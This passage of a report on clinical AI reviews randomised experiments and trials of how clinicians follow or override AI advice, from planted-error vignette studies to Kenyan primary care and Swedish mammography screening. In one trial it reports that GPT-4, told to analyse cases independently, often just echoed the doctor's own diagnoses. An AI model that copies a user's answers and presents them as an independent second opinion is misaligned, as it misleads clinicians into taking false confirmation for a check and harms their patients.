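The CT examples so far have used invented override rates. Real override rates come mostly from experiments in which clinicians diagnose written cases or read images with AI advice, some of it wrong.

### How the experiments work

In a typical experiment, doctors work through vignettes, short written descriptions of patients. Researchers usually adapt these from real cases with known diagnoses. They randomly assign the doctors to work with or without AI advice, or with correct or incorrect advice. Because the assignment is random, a clear difference between the groups is good evidence that the advice caused it.

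Good AI systems make few mistakes, so researchers often add errors deliberately. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

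In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) asked doctors to write, in their own words, three possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the most likely diagnosis and up to three next steps. Two physicians graded each answer without knowing whether the doctor had used AI, because a grader who expected AI to help might mark AI-assisted answers more generously. A score of 75% means that a doctor earned three quarters of the available points, including points for reasoning, not that 75% of the diagnoses were right.

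These experiments can show that advice changes decisions, but they don't reliably show how often it does so on a ward. Participants have no other patients waiting, and their mistakes harm nobody. The vignette also gives them findings that a doctor would normally have to look for. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, which tested an AI assistant in live role-play, notes that most randomised evidence comes from fixed written cases or structured tasks.

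Experiments also plant AI errors far more often than a hospital would tolerate. According to signal detection theory, people who expect more errors should override advice more readily, so participants who notice a few may become more alert than they would be at work. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, found that time pressure seemed to strengthen the influence of the AI's advice. Both points suggest that experiments without time pressure understate how often busy clinicians follow wrong advice. However, clinicians at work can re-examine the patient or ask a colleague, which may help them catch errors.

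### Errors planted in ChatGPT's advice

Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran the trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training on large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. The course covered what the models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically, so the physicians should have been well prepared for AI errors.

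Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, ordinary references, or both. Half the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group each came from.

The group given unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and the group given advice with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Physicians' first-choice diagnoses were right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. Participants could choose whether to look at the advice, and according to NEJM Clinician, about 70% in both groups did.

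The 14-point loss is an average over all six cases, and in three of them both groups received advice of the same quality. If the whole loss came from the other three, scores on those fell by about 28 points. A hospital's AI would be wrong less often. If it were wrong in 5% of cases and each error lowered the score by the same 28 points, the average loss compared with a flawless AI would be only 1.4 points. That would be hard to detect in the hospital's overall figures, even though the whole loss would fall on the few patients whose cases the AI got wrong.

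Laura Zwaan, Adam Rodman and Taro Shimizu objected that the trial shows the ordinary effect of wrong information, not automation bias. A doctor might do just as badly after reading a mistaken referral letter. To show that it mattered that the errors came from AI, the trial would have needed a third group that received the same errors from a human source.

An older experiment made a similar comparison, and its result supports the objection. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes how Susanne Gaube and colleagues gave participants advice written by people, but labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made participants significantly less accurate under either label. The trial in Pakistan is therefore good evidence that trained doctors often fail to catch wrong advice, but weak evidence that they trust machines too much.

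Doctors may follow incorrect AI advice because they trust machines too much or because they find plausible errors hard to spot. The harm to the patient is the same, but the remedy is different. Warning doctors about automation bias, as Article 14 of the AI Act envisages, might help if they are too trusting, but doctors who struggle to spot errors need a way to check the answer.

The trial also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, with 259 clinicians in nine US states. The clinicians chose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure, which can result from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination. For the conditions the AI tended to get wrong, they chose correctly 62% of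 the time on their own and 50% of the time with its predictions. Everyone did the unaided cases first, so tiredness may account for part of the drop.

### Whether doctors and AI do better together

Researchers can measure the harm from bad advice by planting errors in the AI's answers. To find out whether a tool helps overall, they have to leave its answers unaltered and compare how well doctors alone, the AI alone, and doctors using the AI perform.

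In late 2023, Goh and colleagues tested whether access to GPT-4 helped 50 American physicians, who had an hour to work through up to six cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual references, and the rest had only the references. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone had a median of 92%. Goh and colleagues suggested that prompting might explain why GPT-4 scored so much higher alone than the doctors did with its help, since the researchers had refined their own prompt over several versions.

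That result prompted Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, to redesign how doctors and the model worked together. They used the same cases and scoring, but instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case, compare its reasoning with the doctor's, list points of agreement and disagreement, and comment on each diagnosis. Of the 70 physicians, 27 saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other 43 answered first, then consulted the AI and could revise their answers.

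| | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with conventional resources | 75% |
| Doctors with AI as a second opinion | 82% |
| Doctors with AI as a first opinion | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The paper's abstract reports a score of 90% for the AI alone. This is almost certainly a rounded median, since the discussion gives a median of 89.5% and the results section gives a mean of 87%. The abstract compares it with the doctors' mean scores, which makes the AI's lead over the best group of doctors look like five points instead of two. Everett and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the AI alone and the doctors who used it, but they graded only 30 AI answers, so they could have missed a real difference.

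The 75% baseline comes from the first answers of the second-opinion group, so some of that group's improvement may come from looking at the case again, which doctors could do without AI. The first-opinion result doesn't have this problem, because it compares different doctors.

On the final diagnosis and next steps, which the trial calls "clinically actionable decisions", scores rose in 52 second-opinion cases and fell in 12 (8%), 11 of them by one point out of four. These declines occurred even though the trial planted no errors in the AI advice. The scores don't show how badly the worse decisions would have hurt patients, so we can't tell from them whether the gains outweighed the losses.

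Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found a similar pattern in 2024 when they combined the results of 106 experiments from many fields. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. The combination tended to outperform both when the person was better than the AI, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. A likely reason is that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when the AI is wrong.

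*AI Consilium* (2026) cites recent reviews in which clinicians with an LLM outperformed unaided clinicians on average on several measures of diagnosis, though the effects varied and many of the studies had a substantial risk of bias. There is much less evidence of synergy, where a clinician and an LLM together outperform either one alone. Tests that use written case vignettes may also overstate how well the AI performs, because models learn from similar texts and someone has already collected the facts of the case.

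### Explanations and wrong advice

Older evidence suggests that explanations may not help clinicians reject wrong AI advice, even though the reasons given for a wrong answer should look wrong too. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) cites a vignette study by Jabbour's team, in which systematically biased predictions made clinicians less accurate and standard explanations did not prevent it. It also cites research by Buçinca and colleagues, who found that people often rely on mental shortcuts instead of working through an explanation. Designs that force people to think first can reduce this, but they make the software less pleasant to use.

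LLMs can write out their reasoning in ordinary language, which should be easier to check than a coloured box. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups. One group had no AI. The other three each saw one type of GPT-4 output: a diagnosis without a real explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short reasons, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases. GPT-4 made enough errors that the researchers did not plant any.

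| What the radiologist saw | AI's first diagnosis correct | Radiologists gave the AI's diagnosis when it was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step argument | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

(The ranges separate cases where the accompanying explanation was correct from those where it was not.)

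Radiologists who saw the step-by-step argument were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped them notice the AI's errors, but the last column doesn't support this very well. Radiologists gave the AI's wrong diagnosis about as often with the argument as without an explanation. With the argument, they were more willing to accept its correct diagnoses, and the AI was also right slightly more often when it wrote out its reasoning.

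The researchers tried to remove that second advantage. When they adjusted for whether the AI's diagnosis and explanation were correct, the step-by-step group still did better. When they kept only the cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong, the group had no significant advantage, but this restriction also removed many of the cases where the format could have mattered. The step-by-step explanation seems to have made good advice more convincing without making bad advice much easier to reject. The estimate for bad advice is rough because it comes from four cases.

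The ranked list did worst, although doctors are used to working through a list of possible diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look complete, so the radiologist stops thinking of others. A provider that adds such a list to encourage independent thought could therefore discourage it. This would matter less in a hospital with a very accurate model, because radiologists would see fewer wrong lists.

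### Learning from patients that the AI is wrong

Clinicians who use a tool every day see what happens to their patients, so they might learn to distrust bad advice. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this with 223 doctors recruited through an online survey platform. Each doctor saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, decided whether to treat each one, and then found out whether that patient recovered. An "AI" had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive, but the labels were meaningless.

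In the first experiment, with 105 doctors, the drug worked equally well for everyone, and 70% of patients recovered with it and 20% without it. The doctors treated 89% of the patients labelled "high" and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated the drug's effectiveness at 70 out of 100 for patients labelled "high" and 51 for the others, when the correct answer was 50 for both groups. In the second experiment, with 118 doctors, the drug did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The doctors still rated its effectiveness at 68 for patients labelled "high" and 47 for the others.

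The labels shaped the evidence that doctors collected. A doctor who treats 27 of 30 "high" patients leaves only three untreated, and so learns almost nothing about how such patients do without the drug. A tool's mistakes can similarly persist for years if nobody checks what happens to the patients it labels unsuitable for treatment.

The doctors had some excuse for believing the labels. With about 27 treated patients in one group and 17 in the other, they could estimate the difference in recovery rates only to within about 28 percentage points either way, so they could easily have missed a real one. Their mistake about the useless drug is harder to excuse, because the 60 outcomes were enough to estimate its effect to within about 23 points, and their ratings fell outside that range. Some doctors may have misread the question, though, and reported the share of treated patients who recovered,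 which was 70%, close to their answer of 68.

Vinas and colleagues had earlier seen the same pattern in members of the public, in a version of the experiment that did not attribute the labels to AI. This also fits the view of Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu that wrong information misleads people whatever its source. The instructions gave no information about whether anyone had validated the system, and the doctors knew nothing else about the patients. Clinicians would have a better chance of learning if their hospital labelled a tool as experimental and reported its results to them as rates with a comparison group than they have when they see only single outcomes.

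### What repeated use does to the estimates

Most of these experiments last about an hour, and a clinician may behave differently on the thousandth case. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that assist people and found that only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour with repeated use. It defines four effects that a trial should separate. Suppose that four groups of radiologists read difficult scans in the same week. Those who have never used the CT tool read 80% correctly, first-time users 88%, those who have used it for six months 82%, and equally experienced users who have just lost access to it 77%.

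- The immediate effect compares first-time users with people who have never used the tool. Here it is +8 points.
- The habituation effect compares long-term users with first-time users. Here it is −6 points.
- The global effect compares long-term users with people who have never used the tool. It is the sum of the other two, or +2 points.
- The skilling effect compares people who have just lost the tool with those who never had it. Here it is −3 points, which suggests some deskilling.

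A one-hour experiment would mostly measure the +8, and a hospital that bought the tool on that basis would be disappointed. But a short experiment will make a tool look worse than it is if the tool confuses people at first and they later learn its weaknesses.

Many trials randomise cases instead of doctors, so the same doctor sees advice on some cases and not on others. This saves money, but it mixes the effect of having advice on a case with the effect of getting used to advice. If radiologists see the CT tool's advice on half their scans, and half the exposure produces half the habituation, the trial will show a benefit of 5 points when full use would bring 2. Any loss of unaided skill would inflate the figure further, because it would worsen the unassisted readings used for comparison.

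To avoid this, Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" trial. Some clinicians always have the tool and some never do. At staggered times, a third group gains the tool and a fourth loses it. At each point the researchers can compare new users, long-term users, people who have just lost the tool and people who have never had it. This design needs a larger trial, because fewer participants contribute to the comparison of full use with no use. Their calculations assume a tool that makes a single recommendation and doesn't change during the trial, so they would need adapting for most LLMs.

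### Order, cues and training

*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a summary of research from Columbia University's Department of Biomedical Informatics, reports that both physicians and laypeople deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation first. Among physicians, this effect was particularly strong when the LLM also gave an explanation. These findings seem to favour having doctors commit to an answer before they see the AI's.

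But in the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who saw the AI first scored about 9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. The two findings are compatible. GPT-4 scored higher than the unaided doctors in that trial, so deferring to it usually helped. Deferring to a worse tool, or to a good tool on cases where it fails, would do harm. Whether doctors see the AI first should therefore depend on how the tool performs locally and which of its errors are dangerous.

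Having doctors answer first also caused an unintended problem, because they pasted their answers into the system along with the case. GPT-4 had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but it often failed to. In a sample of 29 such cases, its list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it had not seen a doctor's answers. A copied second opinion is worse than none, because the doctor takes the agreement as confirmation. Software could prevent this by sending the model only the case and adding the doctor's answers later.

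One promising trial has tested cues about accuracy. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Every physician saw recommendations with planted errors in three of the cases. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on benchmark tests and a rating of each recommendation, with a traffic light. The researchers calculated the rating by averaging the judgements of three LLMs from different model families. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who didn't (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

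The interval runs from a negligible benefit to a large one, and the trial can't separate the effects of the two cues. The traffic light probably produced most of the benefit, since a general accuracy figure doesn't identify which answers are wrong. If so, the trial shows that other AI models can help doctors find errors, but this depends on the models not making the same mistakes. A green light on a wrong answer could make the doctor more confident in it. In ordinary use most lights would be green, and nobody has shown that doctors would still notice a red one.

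Software that can identify doubtful advice could also hide it. Jabbour and colleagues tested this with the other half of their clinicians, who saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of predictions that were likely to be wrong. The table covers only those predictions.

| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Wrong predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment decisions correct | 62% | 50% | 55% |
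| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Hiding the predictions brought unneeded treatments back to about the level without AI, but clinicians still missed more of the needed ones. They may have taken the lack of a prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, even though every participant had to confirm beforehand that it didn't mean this. The result is more worrying because no real system could hide predictions so accurately. The researchers used the known diagnoses to hide every wrong prediction, along with a few correct ones. Similarly, if the CT tool showed nothing for a difficult scan, a tired radiologist might assume that there was no bleed.

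Among clinicians who had used decision support before, the share of treatments missed was 2 percentage points higher with AI than without it, compared with 13 points higher among those who had not. Jabbour and colleagues treat this as a finding that needs further study, since the experienced group also contained more physicians and fewer nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Still, it suggests that practice with a particular tool, including cases where it gives no advice, may help clinicians more than a general warning about AI.

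The evidence on training is weaker than the prominence of AI literacy in the law suggests. In the first trial in Pakistan, planted errors still misled doctors after 20 hours of training. But every participant had taken the course, so we can't tell whether untrained doctors would have lost 14 points, 20 or 30. To find out, researchers would have to assign the training at random and then give both groups the same flawed advice.

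## Trials with patients

To find out whether AI advice leaves patients better off, researchers have to randomise real care and follow the patients afterwards. Experiments with written cases can't answer this question, and few researchers have run trials with patients. The 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* included 21 studies, of which only one was a randomised trial and none assessed patient outcomes.

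### A safety net in Kenyan clinics

Patients at a Kenyan primary care clinic often see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. Penda Health, a private network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, gives its officers a tool called AI Consult. As an officer fills in the patient's record, the software automatically sends the notes, without the patient's name, to the language model GPT-4o. The response appears as a traffic light. Green means no concerns, yellow offers advice that the officer can open or ignore, and red warns of a possibly serious mistake. Officers don't have to follow any of the advice.

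*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of the tool from April to July 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 103 officers to work with or without it and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. Research assistants who didn't know which group the patients were in phoned them on days 3 and 14. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which covered returning with unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis or death.

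Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. But after adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), where a value below 1 means lower odds of failure with AI.

The likely reason is that the two groups' patients came from different mixes of clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group but only 9% of those in the other group, while another supplied 2% of the AI group and 13% of the other. An invented example with two clinics shows how such a difference can reverse a result.

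| Treatment failures | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | 80 of 2,000 (4%) |
| Clinic B | 50 of 4,000 (1.25%) | 30 of 3,000 (1%) |
| Both clinics | 100 of 5,000 (2.0%) | 110 of 5,000 (2.2%) |

The AI cuts failures by a fifth at each clinic, but its overall failure rate is higher because twice as many of its patients went to clinic A, where failures are common. Comparing patients within each clinic removes this distortion and gives an odds ratio of about 0.8 at both. Adjusting for officers helps similarly, since one officer with many patients and poor results can raise a group's average failure rate.

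The adjusted result makes a benefit plausible but doesn't establish one. The confidence interval runs from 45% lower odds of failure to 8% higher. In absolute terms, the best estimate is 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more. The abstract's conclusion that the AI "did not reduce treatment failure" is stronger than these figures justify. Agweyu and colleagues also call large effects unlikely, but the group without AI had about 20 failures per 1,000 patients, so preventing 13 would be a large effect.

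The trial was too small to settle whether AI reduces treatment failure. Agweyu and colleagues planned it to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%. They partly blame the imprecision on a lower failure rate than they expected, but the rate without AI was exactly the 2% they had assumed. The trial was too small because they had hoped for such a big improvement. By a rough calculation using their other assumptions, a trial would need more than 30,000 patients to detect a fall from 2% to 1.5%.

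Hospitalisation and death were rarer still, at 17 cases without AI and 14 with it. Independent reviewers attributed none to the tool. That is reassuring, but a trial of this size could easily miss a rare harm.

### Officers often rejected good advice

The trial gives clearer evidence about oversight. A panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 of the AI's red alerts and what the officers did about them. The panel rated the AI's output as definitely safe and appropriate in 494 cases and mostly so in 424 (92% combined). It rated 42 outputs as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree and the other 40 as neutral. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel judged the officers' decisions unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases.

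Most of the unjustified decisions must have been failures to follow good advice in full. At most 82 involved advice that the panel didn't rate as safe, and in at most 195 the officer followed the advice in full. That leaves at least 439 decisions that the experts thought were wrong and in which the officer didn't fully follow advice rated as safe.

This is the opposite of what happened in the planted-error experiments, where doctors followed bad advice too readily. Timing is one explanation. Participants in those experiments could consult the AI while still working out an answer, whereas an officer who acts on a red alert has to change something already written down, with the patient in the room. When Penda's staff tested earlier designs, they noticed that if an alert arrived after an officer had explained the plan to the patient, the officer found it awkward to take the plan back.

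But the panel reviewed only red alerts, so its review can't show how often officers relied on a green light when their plan was wrong. Such over-reliance could be common in the same clinics. The experts also worked from records, and an officer may have had a good reason that nobody wrote down, such as a patient who couldn't afford a test.

Still, preparing hospital staff only for automation bias would address the wrong problem in a setting like this one. Warning officers to be sceptical of AI could make them ignore even more of the correct alerts.

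### Why an earlier study of the same tool looked better

A year before the trial's results came out, Penda Health and OpenAI published a more encouraging study of almost the same tool. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians who either had the tool or didn't. Independent physicians rated the notes from 5,666 of these visits without knowing which had involved AI. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

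The studies differ mainly in the outcome they measured. Korom and colleagues counted mistakes in notes, and Agweyu and colleagues counted patients whose treatment failed. Judging by the first study's figures, physicians found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without AI and 49% with it. In Agweyu and colleagues' trial, about 2% of patients had a treatment failure. Most of the errors found in notes therefore seem to do no visible harm within two weeks. In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's investigators, offers as a reason that many conditions in primary care get better without much treatment. If the tool prevented 13% of treatment failures, as it did treatment errors, the failure rate would fall from 2.0% to about 1.7%, a difference too small for the trial to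 distinguish from chance.

Better notes are also weaker evidence of better care when the AI can help write them. In the trial, officers could copy parts of its suggestions into the record. Raters would then see a more complete plan even if the officer had examined the patient no more carefully.

The two studies agree more than their headline findings suggest. The trial also found better notes, with higher odds of an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan, and the earlier study found no clear benefit to patients. On follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. That difference could be due to chance, and the calls produced data for fewer than 40% of patients.

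The two studies also differed in how strongly the clinics encouraged clinicians to use the tool. During the first month of the earlier study, clinicians who could see the alerts left almost as many serious ones unresolved as clinicians whose alerts were hidden. Penda then appointed enthusiastic colleagues as coaches and showed clinicians how they ranked against their peers. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the other group. The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4% in the first month to 13% afterwards. The later trial had no extra incentives to use the tool.

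The coaching seems to have worked, but ranking clinicians by unresolved alerts rewards obedience instead of good judgement, because a clinician who correctly rejects one of the few unsafe alerts gets a worse score. A clinic could instead have experts review a sample of decisions and give feedback when clinicians accept or reject an alert without good reason, although this would cost more.

Making the advice automatic solved only part of the problem, because clinicians still had to act on it. An older version required them to press a button, and *A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns* found that they used it in 22% of 258,106 consultations over eight months in 2024. The paper warns that overconfident clinicians may not ask for help when they need it.

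The trial was also more independent of OpenAI than the earlier study, which OpenAI funded and helped analyse. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, and OpenAI's only role was to give Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool. However, two of the trial's investigators hold stock options in Penda.

### One reader or two in Swedish breast screening

European breast screening programmes usually have two radiologists read each mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could decide which mammograms need both. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to AI-supported reading. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, describe how the second arrangement worked:

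1. The software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, which made up 7% of the total.
3. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas. Radiologists could see the score from the start but had instructions to turn on the marks only after reading the images themselves.
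4. The software flagged about the top 1% as extra-high risk. Radiologists had instructions to recall these women for further tests unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

Radiologists made every recall decision. When the software failed to process 342 examinations, the women received ordinary double reading, the kind of fallback plan the European guidelines recommend.

The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers not detected at screening but diagnosed before the next round or within two years. A screening method that misses more cancers should lead to more interval cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results in January.

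| | Double reading | AI-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) |
| False positives | 765 | 772 |
| Readings by radiologists | 109,692 | 61,248 |
| Interval cancers | 1.76 per 1,000 | 1.55 per 1,000 |
| Sensitivity | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost no increase in false positives. The researchers had decided in advance that AI-supported reading would count as "non-inferior" on interval cancers if they could rule out a rise of 20% or more. It met that standard, with a ratio between the groups of 0.88 and a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval also includes a rise of up to 18%.

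The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening, but the rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers afterwards (about 82 with AI and 93 without). Random groups of this size should have similar numbers of cancers, so the other 65 or so need explaining. Some may be cancers that the next screening round would have found, in which case earlier treatment may help. Others may be overdiagnosis, meaning cancers that would never have caused harm, and chance may account for some. Hernström and colleagues point out that AI support did not increase detection of low-grade in situ cancers, the type most associated with overdiagnosis. But among invasive cancers, the largest increase was in the lowest grade, from 67 to 100. Results from later screening rounds would help separate these explanations.

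In Sweden, radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the women the software flagged as extra-high risk, despite their instructions. Rejecting flags helped to keep false positives level, since recalling every flagged woman would have added hundreds of recalls. In Kenya, experts thought most decisions about red alerts were unjustified. Whether a willingness to override is a fault or a necessity can therefore depend on the tool.

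MASAI's design can't show which part of the arrangement produced the benefit. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a 2026 review, distinguishes between using AI as an independent reader, to decide how many people read a scan, and to mark images. MASAI combined the last two. An English trial of chest X-rays, *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, shows how to separate such effects. Radiology staff could see the AI's marks in both groups, and the researchers randomised only whether the AI set the order of reading. A hospital could test the CT tool's reordered queue in the same way.

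### Taking the human reader away

Some arrangements go further and let AI clear low-risk scans without anyone reading them, like the automatic "no bleed" reports in the CT example. The Spanish trial *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) tested this with 31,301 women. Under the AI strategy, low-risk examinations counted as normal and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. Each examination also went through ordinary double reading, so the researchers could compare the two strategies on the same women. According to AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, the AI strategy excluded about two thirds of examinations from human reading.

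The radiologists' workload was 64% lower, and detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. But recalls rose by 15%, and the strategy failed its non-inferiority test on that measure. Detection and recalls both rose with ordinary digital mammography but stayed about the same with tomosynthesis, which builds a layered image of the breast, so the main benefit there was the time saved.

Radiologists also read every examination in the ordinary way, so they could still catch a cancer on a scan that the AI had cleared. This protected the women in the trial, but it also means the results do not show what happens to patients when no radiologist reads such a scan. A programme that adopted the strategy would need to link cleared scans to later diagnoses to find cancers the AI had missed.

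A 2024 randomised trial by Djinbachian and colleagues compared AI working alone with endoscopists using AI to judge the type of bowel polyps by their appearance. The AI alone did no worse. *The Role of Computational Models in the Detection of Colorectal Carcinoma* cautions that overall accuracy in the trial was limited, so matching the assisted doctors didn't make the AI safe enough to use alone.

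*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in China that varied the human help patients received with a chatbot. Before seeing a specialist, 2,069 patients used the chatbot alone, used it with a staff member's support, or didn't use it. The chatbot asked patients about their symptoms and wrote a report for the specialist. Consultations averaged 3.1 minutes with the chatbot alone, 3.2 with staff support and 4.4 without the chatbot. Patients who used it alone rated communication with their doctor as easier than patients who didn't use it (4.0 against 3.4 out of 5), although they knew which group they were in.

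Tao and colleagues conclude that the chatbot can operate autonomously. That is reasonable for collecting a medical history, but staff in this trial helped patients use the chatbot, and a specialist saw every patient. The trial therefore doesn't show that medical oversight is unnecessary.

Its check for automation bias is also weaker than it sounds. The researchers trained a classifier to tell apart doctors' notes written with and without the chatbot's report, and it did little better than chance. They call this compelling evidence that doctors did not simply adopt the AI's conclusions. But if the chatbot usually suggests the same common diagnoses that doctors would make, notes copied from its report could look like any others. A stronger test would measure how often doctors repeated the chatbot's mistakes.

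### Requirements that trials seldom test

These trials mostly measure safety, accuracy and workload. They seldom test whether patients understand the AI's role in their care or can contest a result, even though guidelines require both.

Good trial design can conflict with transparency. In Kenya, patients learned during the consent process that clinicians might use AI, but they did not know whether their own clinician had it, and they never saw its advice. This made their reports of recovery more reliable, but it also kept them from questioning a particular recommendation, so equal satisfaction in the two groups is weak evidence of whether patients accept AI advice. In MASAI, women received information with their screening invitation and could opt out. Only 172 of 106,106 did, perhaps because the others approved, trusted the screening programme or hadn't read the letter.

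Trials can measure understanding. *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* reports a Chinese trial with 2,113 participants whose main outcome was health awareness. The group that prepared with a chatbot scored 2.95 on average, against 2.34 for the others. However, this outcome covers knowledge about health, not knowledge about how AI affects a decision.

Trials do better on fairness, but only for some groups. Tao and colleagues compared results by age, sex, education and income, and consultations became shorter in all groups. MASAI reported sensitivity by age and breast density but had no data on ethnicity, although up to 35% of the women invited had an immigrant background. For privacy reasons, Swedish clinics don't routinely collect ethnicity data.

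Recording ethnicity would have been of limited help. If 35% of MASAI's interval cancers had occurred in women with an immigrant background, that group would have had about 29 with AI and 33 without. Even if the ratio for these women were 0.88, as in the whole trial, its confidence interval would run from about 0.5 to 1.5, so the trial could not rule out a substantial increase in missed cancers. Several screening programmes would need to pool their results to detect such an increase.

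Testing contestability requires a different kind of trial. A screening programme could offer randomly selected women their AI risk score, an explanation of how many people had read their scan, and another human reading on request. Researchers could then measure whether the women understood the information, how many asked for the extra reading, and how often it changed the result.

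## AI systems in routine clinical use

A trial of an AI tool lasts months or a few years, and staff know researchers are watching. A hospital may use the tool for much longer, through software updates, new equipment, staff shortages and changes in its patient population. Records from routine use show how the tool performs under a real workload. They can also reveal problems that develop too slowly for a trial to detect, including drift, a change in a model's performance after its release.

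However, routine records usually lack a fair comparison. If a hospital installs the CT tool in the same month it hires two more radiologists, nobody can tell from its figures which change reduced missed bleeds. A tool can also alter the records that people later use to judge it.

### Sepsis alerts that are usually wrong

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the patient's own organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, released a model that predicts sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The model performed poorly in a 2021 external validation, in which outside researchers test a model on new patients. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) reports that in early research on admitted patients, the model had a sensitivity of 33%, and only 12% of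 the patients it flagged had sepsis. So for every 100 patients with sepsis, it missed 67 and raised false alarms about roughly 240 other people.

Part of the problem was that the model used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so an alert at that point adds little.

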